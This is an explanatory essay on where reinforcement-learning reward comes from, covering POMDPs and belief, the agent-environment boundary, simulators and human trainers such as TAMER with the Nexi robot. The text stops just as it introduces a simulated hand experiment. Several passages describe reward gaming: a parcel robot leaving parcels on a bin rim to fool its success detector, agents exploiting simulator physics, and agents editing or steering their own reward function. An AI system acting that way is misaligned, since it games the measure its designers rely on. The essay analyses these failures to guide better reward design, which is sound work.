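# Where Reward Comes From: External Trainers and Internally Generated Reward in Autonomous Agents and Robots

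## Reward, true states and observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program is called the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. After acting, the agent receives a number, the *reward*, that scores how things went, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward it collects. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, and psychologists use related ideas to describe how animals learn.

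In a video game, the score supplies the reward. A warehouse or a kitchen has no score, so a person or a system must observe what happened and decide whether to reward it. What the agent learns depends on who or what makes that judgment and how much they can observe.

### One cycle of learning

A robot arm can learn to place parcels in bins by repeating four steps. First, it observes the table and the bins through a camera image. It then acts by moving or by opening its gripper. The rule that turns what it has observed into an action is its *policy*. Next, it receives a reward, which is positive if a parcel has just landed in the right bin and zero otherwise. Finally, the learning algorithm updates the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

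"Reward" here can mean the reward signal or the reward function. The *reward signal* is the number that reaches the learning algorithm at each step. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number from states, actions or observations. Of the two, the algorithm uses only the signal, so it applies the same update rule whether or not the number is correct.

The agent does not simply chase the next reward, since a good action now may pay off only later. What it tries to make large is the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later ones counting for less:

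$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward signal at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the sum finite when the task never ends (for $\gamma$ below 1 and rewards of limited size) and favours reaching a goal sooner. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma$ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

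The return also has a recursive form, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, which adds the current reward to the discounted return from the next step. A reward at the end of a task therefore raises the return from the steps that led to it, so a robot rewarded only for delivering a parcel can still learn to reach for it. A mistaken reward affects the returns from earlier steps in the same way.

### Agents that see the true state

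The standard mathematical model of this cycle is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four components:

- $S$, the set of possible states of the world;
- $A$, the set of actions open to the agent;
- $T(s, a, s')$, the transition function, which gives the probability that the world ends up in state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
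- $R(s, a)$, the reward function, which gives the immediate reward to expect for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

Some versions add a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The robot's state therefore has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as where each parcel lies and whether the gripper is holding one.

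In an MDP, the agent may be uncertain about what an action will do, but it always sees the *true state*, the way the world actually is at that moment. Under this assumption, it hardly matters who provides the reward, because a robot that knows the reward function can compute the same reward as a supervisor who applies that function.

### Agents that see only observations

Real robots cannot be sure of their true state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe one that uses a map to find its way around a large office building. It sometimes overshoots when it turns, and sometimes a corridor looks like a corner, or a T-junction like an L-junction. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but not know whether the floor is the fourth or the seventh.

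The *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is the standard model for such cases. Its roots lie in control theory and operations research: Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Åström from 1965 and by Smallwood and Sondik from 1973. A POMDP keeps the four components of an MDP and adds two:

- $\Omega$, the set of observations that the agent's sensors may deliver;
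- $O(s', a, o)$, the observation function, which gives the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has brought the world into state $s'$.

It also needs a starting point, $b_0$, which gives the probability of each state before the agent has observed anything. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Two different states can produce the same observation. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action.

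A POMDP has the same reward function as an MDP, $R(s, a)$, which depends on the true state even though the agent can no longer see that state. Kaelbling and colleagues define it this way, and *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) still uses the same definition. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) notes that an agent that does not know the state therefore does not know the reward it accumulates.

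A planner that has the whole model in advance, including the reward function, can compute which policy will do best on average without ever receiving a reward. An agent that learns from experience does need to receive rewards, because it uses them to update its policy or value estimates. In *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025), the agent receives $r(s, a)$ after every action. This reward is computed from the true state, but the agent's sensors give it only an observation, so a person or system that can see the true state must compute the reward. A simulator can do this easily because it holds the true state in memory. In a warehouse, the same assumption would require an outside observer who knows the true state at every step.

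*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) uses a less common definition of a POMDP, in which reward is a function of the observation alone. An agent can always compute such a reward for itself, without the bystander. But two situations that look the same must then give the same reward, even if the parcel is in the bin in one and on the floor in the other.

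### Belief

An agent that cannot see the true state can still keep track of how likely each state is. These probabilities, given everything it has observed and done, are its *belief*. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the agent gives to state $s$; over all states the probabilities add up to 1. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, the agent replaces $b$ with a new belief $b'$ by means of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

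$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum on the right gives the predicted probability of each possible new state $s'$, adding the probabilities of reaching it from each earlier state, weighted by how probable that earlier state was. The factor $O(s', a, o)$ then corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The denominator is the overall probability of receiving that observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

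Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four squares running west to east. Only the third square, the goal, looks different from the others. Each move takes the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays where it is. The agent initially assigns a probability of one third to each of the three plain squares. It then tries to move east and does not see the goal. Based on the move alone, the probabilities for the four squares would be roughly 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. But the agent would have recognised the goal, so the goal's probability becomes zero, and rescaling the others gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, it assigns a probability of 0.74 to the last square.

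Although the agent is unsure where it is in this corridor, it can always tell whether it has succeeded, because no other position looks like the goal. In many real tasks, success is harder to recognize from observations.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent should keep a set of probabilities rather than a single best guess, which would be simpler, because a lost agent ought to behave differently from a confident one. A lost agent may do better to ask for directions or read a sign first. A POMDP makes no formal distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most do some of both. The best policy weighs what the agent would learn against what it would lose by taking the detour.

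A belief also lets the agent estimate a reward that it cannot see. The agent weights the reward for each possible state by the probability of that state and adds up the results: $\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this may seem strange, as if the agent earned reward for "merely believing that it is in good states". They respond that the belief comes from a correct model of the world and of the sensors, so its probabilities are the true ones. This defence is sound, but only as far as the model is correct.

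Updating the belief requires both $T$ and $O$, so an agent that learns without a model of its world cannot do it, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. Even with a model, the update takes heavy computation, which they consider difficult to fit on a robot's embedded hardware. Murphy calls exact computation of the belief and the best policy "wildly intractable". Many learning systems instead use a cruder memory, such as the last few observations and actions. That can be enough for choosing actions, but it does not by itself give a probability that the task is done.

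### The parcel robot and its two possible judges

The designers of the parcel robot want it to earn reward only when a parcel lands in the right bin. The parcel's actual location is part of the true state. The *ground-truth reward* is the reward that the true state warrants under the intended task, and the reward signal may not match it.

Suppose a scanner at each bin logs the barcode of every parcel that drops in, so the supervisor knows which parcels went into which bin. The robot has only its camera, and its arm may block the view as the parcel falls. A parcel can also come to rest on the rim of the bin, look delivered, and slide off a moment later. Or the camera may show a similar parcel that was already in the bin from an earlier run.

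If the supervisor sends the reward, the robot has an *external trainer*: a person, program or simulator outside the agent that decides when to reward it. If the robot computes the reward from its own sensors, memory or model, the reward is *internally generated*. (Whether the piece of software that does the computing counts as part of the agent or of its environment is a separate matter, on which textbooks differ.)

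A supervisor's reward can give the robot information that its sensors miss. If the robot releases a parcel behind its own arm, out of its camera's view, and then receives a reward, it can infer that the parcel landed where it should. The reward has acted as an extra sensor, and in this case a better one than the camera. Internally generated reward cannot add information in this way, because it is computed from what is already in the robot's sensors, memory or model.

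Should the supervisor or the robot decide whether the parcel arrived, and what happens to learning if that decision is wrong? The supervisor knows whether it arrived but may not always be there. The robot could decide instead, since it is always there, but it sometimes has to guess.

A *false positive*, a judgement that the robot earned reward when it did not, makes the robot more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. A missed success has the opposite effect, because the robot gets no reward for a correct delivery. If such errors are random, they may average out over many parcels. Errors that the robot's own behaviour can cause are more worrying. If parcels left on the rim look delivered, and the rim is easier to reach than the bin, every update makes the robot more likely to leave parcels on the rim.

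## Is reward part of the agent or part of its environment?

When the parcel robot judges its own deliveries, a program on its onboard computer turns camera images into reward. Most people would call that program part of the agent, but the best-known textbook on reinforcement learning places it in the environment, though some researchers disagree. Much of the dispute is about what "agent" means. The rest, which matters more, is about who can tell whether the parcel arrived.

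### A boundary at the limit of control

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The parcel robot can choose to send a "close" command to its gripper, but it cannot simply choose that a parcel be in the bin. It has to grip and lift the parcel, which may fail, so the parcel belongs to the environment. The motors, arm joints and camera also belong to the environment, since the learning program can only send them commands or receive their readings, and the agent in this sense is therefore much smaller than the robot.

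Sutton and Barto place reward in the environment, even though they accept that robots and animals presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies. They treat the computation as external because it defines the agent's task, and an agent should not be able to change its task at will. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to do the task, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

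One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. A learning agent on board decides whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to base and recharge. It observes only whether the battery is high or low. Each can brings a reward of 1, and a flat battery, after which someone has to rescue the robot, brings a reward of −3. The battery, gripper and navigation system are part of the robot but outside the agent.

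In the 1998 edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto place the source of reward outside the agent because they want the agent to have only imperfect control over its goal. It should not be able to "simply decree that the reward has been received". They add that an agent may still define internal rewards for itself, as many learning methods do.

Many agents also estimate a state's *value*, meaning how much reward is likely to follow from it. This estimate resembles reward, but the agent is free to revise it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, warn against confusing the two, which is easy to do because engineers use the word "critic" both for the part of the environment that issues rewards and for the part of the agent that predicts them, the "adaptive critic". If the parcel robot overestimates the value of approaching a bin from the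 left, later rewards will correct the estimate. But if the reward rule gives reward for parcels on the rim, the learning algorithm has nothing to correct the rule with.

Sutton and Barto treat the boundary between agent and environment as a choice. In their driving example, the actions could be presses on the accelerator, the turning force on the tyres, the twitches of the driver's muscles, or decisions about where to go. One robot may also contain several agents, each with its own boundary, so that one agent's decisions form part of the situation another faces.

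Engineers can treat a step that pre-processes camera images as part of the agent or as part of the environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this choice changes the value functions. The same theoretical analysis can then give different performance guarantees for two descriptions of one problem. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the traditional distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow.

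The field also has no definition of "agent" that would settle whether reward is part of one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers have a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent, and they list the boundary between the two among the open questions. SensorimotorAI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* (2026) summarises a talk in which Abel made the same complaint about the word "agency". It is hard to see what experiment could show which side of the boundary reward belongs on, and a boundary can only be more or less useful for a given purpose.

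### Reward signals inside the body

*Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, states that "all reward signals are generated inside the agent". This appears to contradict the textbook, even though Barto co-wrote both.

Their reasoning starts from psychologists' distinction between a reward, which is an object or event such as food, and a reward signal, which the brain produces in response. How strong a signal food produces depends partly on how hungry the animal is. The number that a learning algorithm receives corresponds to the signal, so on this view it always comes from inside.

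The contradiction disappears once the environment has two parts, as Singh and colleagues propose. The *external environment* is the world outside the animal or robot. The *internal environment* consists of the systems that are inside the body but outside the learning agent. One cycle then runs as follows:

1. The external environment affects the body's sensors.
2. The internal environment turns what they deliver into a state and a reward signal, and passes both to the learning agent.
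3. The learning agent makes a decision, such as to reach to the left.
4. The internal environment carries out the decision with muscles or motors, which changes the external environment.

All reward signals come from the internal environment, so they originate inside the animal but outside the learning agent. Singh and colleagues say that their refinement does not materially change the framework and is meant to prevent misunderstanding.

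For the parcel robot, the external environment contains the table, the parcels, the bins and the supervisor. The internal environment contains the camera, the arm and the program that checks the images. If the supervisor sends rewards by radio, a receiver on the robot turns each transmission into a number, so even this reward signal arises, strictly speaking, inside the robot. Describing the reward as "inside the agent" is correct but not very informative, because the phrase covers two very different things, a receiver that passes on the verdict of someone who has read the bin scanner's log and a program that guesses from a picture.

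### Goldberg's argument

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, rejects the textbook's placement of reward altogether. The argument was in circulation by about the end of 2025, when the blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* restated it and credited Goldberg and another researcher, Hadi Vafaii. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The world only changes state. It does not hand out rewards.
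2. The agent observes the change and interprets it as good or bad.
3. So the reward function belongs to the agent.

The blog post compares reward to colour. Photons exist outside the brain, but the brain constructs colour from the signals it receives, and reward must likewise be an inference from changes in the world.

The premise that the world only changes state is true of a warehouse, where no number appears when a parcel lands in a bin. It is even true of some board games. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes how DeepMind's researchers trained a program to play Go with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and zero at every other step. The stones on the board do not always determine this reward, because rule sets for Go disagree about the result in a few rare cases. The researchers therefore had to adopt a rule set that gives a computable score for any game.

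Still, this premise does not conflict with the textbook, because Goldberg's "world" is whatever lies outside the agent's body, whereas Sutton and Barto's environment also covers most of the body, including the part that computes reward. But the world also contains people, and a supervisor who presses a reward button does seem to hand out rewards. Goldberg's defenders could reply that a button press is just another change of state for the robot to interpret. That is fair, but the premise then holds for every robot, supervised or not, and gives no reason to treat the two cases differently.

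The premise that the agent interprets the change is plausible for animals, if "agent" means the whole animal. A dog has to hear the clicker, and a child can mistake praise for mockery. The premise is often false for machines, because a simulator computes reward from the true state without using the agent's observations.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if whatever does the interpreting is part of the agent. Sutton and Barto deny this. They agree that the computation probably happens inside the body, but they place it in the environment because the learner cannot change it at will. Goldberg's argument gives no reason to draw the agent's boundary at the skin rather than at the limit of what the learner can control.

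Reward in a POMDP depends on the true state, so a robot is guaranteed to compute it correctly on board only if its sensors reveal everything the reward depends on. Goldberg's picture shows this problem, while the usual textbook diagram, with an arrow labelled "reward" running from environment to agent, leaves it out. Goldberg's picture is therefore more realistic for a robot without a supervisor.

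### What a fixed external reward is good for

Suppose two parcel robots each judge their own deliveries, and one records 95 successes in 100 attempts while the other records 80. If the first robot counts parcels on the rim as delivered, it may well be the worse of the two, and no one could tell from the robots' records.

Mathewson argues that the main advantage of external reward is that it provides a single ground-truth standard for comparing different agents fairly, and that this comparison is no longer possible if reward is part of the agent. With internal reward, however, whoever builds the environment doesn't have to design a reward for it, and its own signal may be easier for the agent to interpret.

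Agents that learn from different reward functions can still be compared fairly, but this requires a common external measure, which the agents do not have to learn from. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, use two reward functions. The *objective reward function* is fixed and expresses what the designer wants. The agent learns from the *agent reward function*, which the designer can choose freely. The designer can therefore let each agent learn from its own reward function and score all of them by the objective one. In the warehouse, engineers could fit scanners to the bins for a week of testing and then remove them.

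A fixed reward is also supposed to stop an agent from redefining success. If the parcel robot could rewrite its reward function, the rule with the highest return would be one that pays for doing nothing. Sutton and Barto exclude this by definition, which is reasonable in a mathematical model. In an actual robot the definition protects nothing: if the learning program has permission to edit the file that contains the reward rule, the rule is within its control, whatever the diagram shows. (Agents that alter their own reward are a subject in themselves.)

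Designers may have reason to let an agent revise its reward function, for instance when they cannot state the task exactly and want it to learn what they meant. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while optimising for it. Such an agent can have an incentive to steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn. So even when an agent learns its reward function, the procedure by which evidence changes that function has to stay outside the agent's control.

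### Four separate questions

Mathewson asks where reward will come from once agents leave games and simulators. The usual problem in reinforcement learning is how to learn efficiently from a given reward signal. Mathewson's *Reward Problem* is how to get a meaningful signal for every new task and setting without a great deal of human work each time. People could write rewards for games because they had also written the games, but "we do not program the world".

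Mathewson says reward comes from "Humans", and two video game examples support this. In both, people used data from the game to define what counted as doing well. For Dota, OpenAI's researchers based the reward on several signals from the game, with weights that experts on the game had chosen. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. In Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers rewarded a driving program for its progress around the track. They found that it could earn plenty of reward by following a fast opponent without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking.

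This is a good answer, but to a different question from the one that Sutton and Barto were answering. "Is reward external or internal?" can mean any of these:

- *Who specifies the reward function?* Mathewson's answer is people.
- *Where does the computation take place?* For Barto, Singh and Lewis, it is inside the animal or robot.
- *What information does the computation use?* The sound part of Goldberg's argument is about this.
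- *Who can change the reward function?* Sutton and Barto draw their boundary so that the learning agent cannot.

The answers can vary independently, as five common kinds of reward show.

| Reward | Who specifies it | Where the computation takes place | What information it uses | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | The game's designers or the researchers | In the game program | The true state of the game | The programmers |
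| Person with a clicker | That person | In the person's head | What the person sees and remembers | The person, at any moment |
| Battery gauge | Engineers | On the robot | A reading of the robot's own charge | Engineers |
| Curiosity | Researchers | In the agent's own software | Observations and the agent's prediction errors | Researchers |
| Learned success detector | Engineers and the people who label its examples | On the robot or on a server | Usually camera images | Whoever retrains it |

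A game score is external by every test. IDEAL Course's *Interactional motivation in agents and robots* contrasts this convenient case, where the designer programs reward as a function of the simulated environment's state, with a robot, where someone must supply a "reward button".

A person with a clicker may follow no explicit rule, and may click today for something they ignored yesterday. Mathewson notes that people are sometimes noisy, lazy or inconsistent, and that many methods therefore train a model of the person's feedback to smooth it out. When a robot learns from such a model, a program, possibly on board the robot, computes the reward instead of the person, but the standard still comes from the person.

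When reward is based on a battery gauge, everything except the reward specification is inside the robot. Singh and colleagues describe systems that monitor variables such as power, fuel or temperature and generate reward when a need is satisfied. For example, a robot could earn reward in proportion to the charge it gains at its dock. By Sutton and Barto's rule, this reward is still external, because the learning agent can raise the reading only by going to the dock. If the gauge were faulty, the robot would earn reward for charge it does not have.

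Curiosity is the hardest of the five to place. Barto and colleagues describe a scheme Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s that rewards an agent for *improving* its predictions. The agent gets no reward just for predicting correctly, so it stops getting reward from parts of the world it already predicts well. Researchers set the formula and the agent cannot edit it, but the agent's own learning changes which experiences bring reward.

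A learned success detector is a model that estimates, typically from images, whether a task is complete. The robot may be unable to edit the model, but it can still strongly influence the output because its actions affect what the camera records, as when it leaves a parcel on the rim.

Whether a reward is correct depends far more on the information used to compute it than on where it is computed. Suppose the program that reads the bin scanners moves from a warehouse server to the robot's onboard computer but still receives the scanners' data. Its judgements are exactly as accurate as before. If someone then disconnects the scanners and gives the program the camera images instead, it starts making mistakes, even though its location hasn't changed. Likewise, a supervisor who watches from across the room is outside the robot but may know less about the parcel than the robot does.

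### Internally generated and intrinsic reward

The term *intrinsic reward* adds to the confusion because it sounds like another name for internally generated reward. It comes from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward, and psychologists came to call such behaviour intrinsically motivated. In reinforcement learning, intrinsic reward is for things like novelty, play or learning rather than for an assigned task. Internally generated reward can be for anything, including the assigned task.

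Barto and colleagues consider the tempting definition on which extrinsic reward signals come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside, and they reject it. A food signal depends on something outside the animal, the food, and something inside it, how full it is. A curiosity signal depends on outside events and on how well the animal can predict them. Since both mix the two kinds of information, location cannot tell them apart. (Their own view, which rests on simulated evolution, is that extrinsic and intrinsic reward differ only by degree.)

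A robot's reward can be internally generated, intrinsic, both, or neither. Curiosity is normally both. Reward from the parcel robot's onboard success detector is internally generated but not intrinsic, because it is given for completing the assigned task. Reward from the battery gauge is also internally generated, and is more like hunger than curiosity. A game score is neither internally generated nor intrinsic. Reward would be intrinsic but externally supplied if a simulator recorded the robot's true position and rewarded it for entering rooms it had rarely visited.

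*Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* at one point conflates the two ideas by treating a reward that is wholly intrinsic to the agent as a violation of the textbook's assumption that reward comes from the environment. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, such a reward can still come from the environment, since a fixed curiosity formula that the learner cannot rewrite counts as part of the environment, like the battery. The post's main objection to intrinsic reward is that the common versions are a poor model of human curiosity. People have studied the night sky for thousands of years even though it is highly predictable, while an agent that sought only surprises would soon ignore it.

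The difference matters most when sensors are unreliable. A success detector can be wrong about the world, for example by reporting that a parcel is in the bin when it is not. A curiosity reward of Schmidhuber's type depends on how well the agent predicts its own observations, and the agent can check each prediction against the next observation. A robot with a poor camera can therefore compute its curiosity reward correctly while misjudging many of its deliveries. But the curiosity reward cannot replace the success detector, because the robot could get a lot of curiosity reward by dropping parcels on the floor and learning to predict how they bounce.

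## External trainers: what they know and what they miss

An external trainer may be a program that reads the exact position of every object or a person who watches a video from one angle. Programs that can read the true state come closest to the outside observer that the standard POMDP assumes.

### The reinforcement program

In the 1990s Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti developed a method called robot shaping, named after the way psychologists train laboratory animals by rewarding each step towards the behaviour they want. An engineer writes a *reinforcement program*, which scores the robot's behaviour while the robot learns. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, by Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, describes this program as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour. Learning turns the specification into a controller, the software that drives the motors. The controller can then suit details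 of the robot and its surroundings that the engineer never knew about, such as a wheel that slips. The program also only has to produce a number, whereas supervised learning would need an error value for every step.

Urzelai and colleagues point out that training of this kind can go wrong in two ways. The robot may fail to learn what the program teaches, or it may learn correctly from a program that teaches the wrong thing. A high score from the reinforcement program rules out only the failure to learn. Someone has to assess the robot's behaviour by other means to find out whether the program is right.

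In their own experiments, the reinforcement program for each part of the controller used only the sensor data available to that part. The engineers wrote the program and the learner could not alter it, but the program had no information that the robot lacked. Learning switched on whenever a part's performance fell below a threshold, for example 90% positive signals. If the sensors made bad behaviour look good, the score would stay above the threshold and learning would never restart.

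A mistaken punishment also pushed the robot towards the opposite of a good command. The controller's output was a string of ones and zeros that set the motor command. After a positive signal, the learning rule made the same string more likely in that situation. After a negative one, it treated the string with every digit flipped as correct.

Robot shaping worked on physical machines for simple behaviours. In *Robot shaping* (1994), Dorigo and Colombetti trained simulated and real robots and found that the simulation results carried over smoothly to the real ones.

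### A sensor for reward and punishment

Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) wanted to train an agent to perform actions in sequence. A robot that reacts only to what it senses at the moment can do this if each step changes what it senses. The parcel robot could grip when it sees a parcel and drive to a bin when its gripper is full. Colombetti and Dorigo call this a *pseudosequence*. In a proper sequence, the right action also depends on the robot's internal state. For example, a robot that alternates between two identical bins must remember which one it served last.

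They found that a robot learns proper sequences better if it and its trainer can communicate. They introduced the *reinforcement sensor* for messages from trainer to robot. This input tells the robot whether the last reinforcement was a reward or a punishment. The robot already receives the reinforcement, but normally only the learning algorithm uses it, and the policy does not get it as an input. With the sensor, the policy can contain a rule such as "if the last move brought punishment, go to the other bin".

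Once the robot had this sensor, it developed rules during training for recovering from errors. Without the sensor, a robot may be unable to tell that it has just made a mistake, and its policy changes only gradually over many trials. The sensor lets it respond on the next move. But these rules help only while someone or something continues to judge the robot, so a robot that will later work alone cannot depend on them.

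Colombetti and Dorigo also let the robot send messages to the trainer, because its visible behaviour did not always give the trainer enough information to decide whether a move was right. If the parcel robot should go to the left bin but sets off towards a point between the two bins, even a trainer who knows the exact position of everything in the room cannot tell which bin it is heading for unless the robot signals its choice. They also tried teaching the robot to coordinate its behaviour in a simpler setting, where its moves were unambiguous, and then transferring what it had learned to the harder one.

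A trainer who comments on every move will sometimes be wrong. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) combined a trainer's immediate comments with a delayed reward that a simulated robot earned only on reaching a target. They used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward will follow from each action, and proposed two new algorithms that could benefit from a trainer's comments even when some were wrong or misleading. The delayed reward gives the algorithm evidence to weigh against bad advice, which a robot rewarded only by its trainer lacks.

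### Simulators that compute reward from exact positions

Inside a simulator, a program can compute reward from the true state without any sensing. The parcel robot, for example, might receive a reward of 1 when the parcel lies within the walls of the right bin and the gripper has let go, even if the arm blocks the camera.

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of lecture notes, describes the usual way to train a robot in simulation. Engineers build or choose a simulator, run many copies of the training environment in parallel, train a policy by reinforcement learning and load it onto the real robot. The simulator can run faster than real time and reset itself after every attempt. It also supplies quantities hard to measure in a real room, such as contact forces, the exact shape of the ground and the position and orientation of each object.

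The real robot will not have those quantities, so its policy has to work without them. Slides for a Stanford course (2026) describe two ways to do this. In one, engineers train a "teacher" policy with access to almost everything in the simulator, then train a "student" policy to imitate it using only a history of readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. In the other, they train a single policy on sensor readings and give the extra information only to the critic, the component that predicts future reward. FALCON, a system for humanoid robots, uses the second method. Its policy receives the robot's current body readings and those from four earlier steps, while the critic also receives the velocity of the robot's base and the forces on its hands.

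Once the policy is on the real robot, it needs neither the critic nor the reward program. The parcel robot has stopped learning, so it no longer has to recognise a successful delivery. Training on the true state can even teach it to cope with poor sensors. In simulation, the robot earns nothing for a parcel on the rim of the bin, even if it looks delivered on camera, so it earns more reward if it learns to give each parcel an extra push. But if the warehouse later switches to slippery packaging, the robot has no reward signal to adapt with.

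In late 2026, Vedder argued in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that simulation is the way to make robots reliable. Vedder expects robot learning to follow the path of language models, which first learned to imitate text and then improved through reinforcement learning on problems with scored answers. Robot models are still at the imitation stage and have similar problems with reliability. Vedder thinks it untenable for people to keep correcting a model on every new task, and instead proposes copying real tasks into a traditional simulator, training the robot there by reinforcement learning, and returning it to the real world. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win.

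World Labs is investing in the idea. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announces that it has taken over SceniX, whose software turns one physical task into many simulated variations for training and testing.

The comparison with language models has a weakness, though. Language models train on real mathematics problems, whereas a simulated parcel is only a model of a parcel. For some tasks, simulation is good enough. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and that the physical robot then walked "with no tweaks or changes". Lee adds that the strategy works less well for many other tasks.

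One reason is that a learning agent may discover actions that succeed only because the simulation is inaccurate. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes agents that learned to exploit a physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates how objects move. If simulated cardboard has too much friction, the parcel robot may learn to lift each parcel by one corner. Every reward in training is correct, because the simulated parcel does reach the simulated bin, but in the warehouse a parcel lifted this way slips out of the gripper.

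Engineers try to prevent this by calibrating the simulator against real measurements, or by randomly varying properties such as friction so that the policy cannot rely on one value. Random variation helps only with the properties they think to vary. The simulator has complete information about its own world, but that does not help if the simulated world differs from the warehouse in a way that matters.

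### TAMER and a robot trained with two buttons

People can judge tasks that no one has simulated. In 2008 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, which lets a person train an agent simply by signalling approval or disapproval. It works in three steps:

1. The trainer reacts slightly late, so the algorithm divides each signal among the agent's most recent actions.
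2. From these examples, it learns a model $\hat{R}_H(s, a)$ that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$.
3. The agent chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

TAMER ignores rewards from later actions, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. Knox and Stone reason that a person who approves of a move has already considered where it will lead. Ignoring later rewards makes learning simpler, but the trainer must indicate the right action in every situation instead of just rewarding the final result. The method also treats each signal as a full judgement of the recent behaviour, and makes no allowance for a trainer who failed to see something.

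*Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (Knox and Stone) demonstrated the method on Tetris, where the whole board is on the screen. A physical robot is harder to train because the trainer and the robot may perceive different things. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal) studied this problem with Nexi, a wheeled robot.

The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for a reward of +1 and another for −1. The robot, Nexi, could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. It chose among these actions based on its distance and angle to an object on the floor, which the trainer could move. Infrared cameras tracked both the robot and the object.

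Knox and colleagues assumed that each button press referred to something that happened 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. If Nexi had switched from turning to moving forward half a second before the press, each action would receive half the credit. To predict the reward for an action, the program took the square root of the number of earlier examples of that action and averaged that many of the most similar ones, so with 100 examples it averaged ten. Averaging limited the effect of any one mistaken press.

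The trainer taught Nexi five behaviours without changing the algorithm. In one, it drove up to the object and stopped. In another, it stopped about two feet away, as a person might in conversation, and in a third it turned its back. It also learned to turn from side to side, as if in a tantrum, when someone took the object away, and to move off when the object came up behind it. Teaching it to drive up to the object took 27.3 minutes of active training in a 38.5-minute session. The only trainer was Knox, who had helped invent the method, so the study does not show how well other people could train the robot.

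Nearly all of the unsuccessful sessions failed because the trainer was mistaken about what the robot was doing or perceiving. One cause was a delay between commands and movements. Nexi could still be turning for a moment after the command had changed to moving forward, so a press meant for the turn might be credited to the forward movement. The researchers chose longer actions, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 for the others, to give the trainer time to see each one and respond.

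The most common cause of failure was the object moving out of the cameras' range. Nexi's estimate of its position then stopped changing, while the trainer could still see where it was. Suppose the cameras lost the object when it was in front of Nexi, and the trainer then carried it round to the left. If Nexi turned left, the trainer would be correct to press the reward button, but the algorithm would link the reward to the wrong state and learn to turn left when the object is in front.

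In these sessions the trainer knew more about the world than the robot did, but training failed because the trainer did not know what the robot was failing to see. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, which served the same purpose as Colombetti and Dorigo's messages from robot to trainer.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

Nexi's trainer could at least see the room clearly. In an experiment with a simulated robot hand, the human judges saw only the view from one camera.

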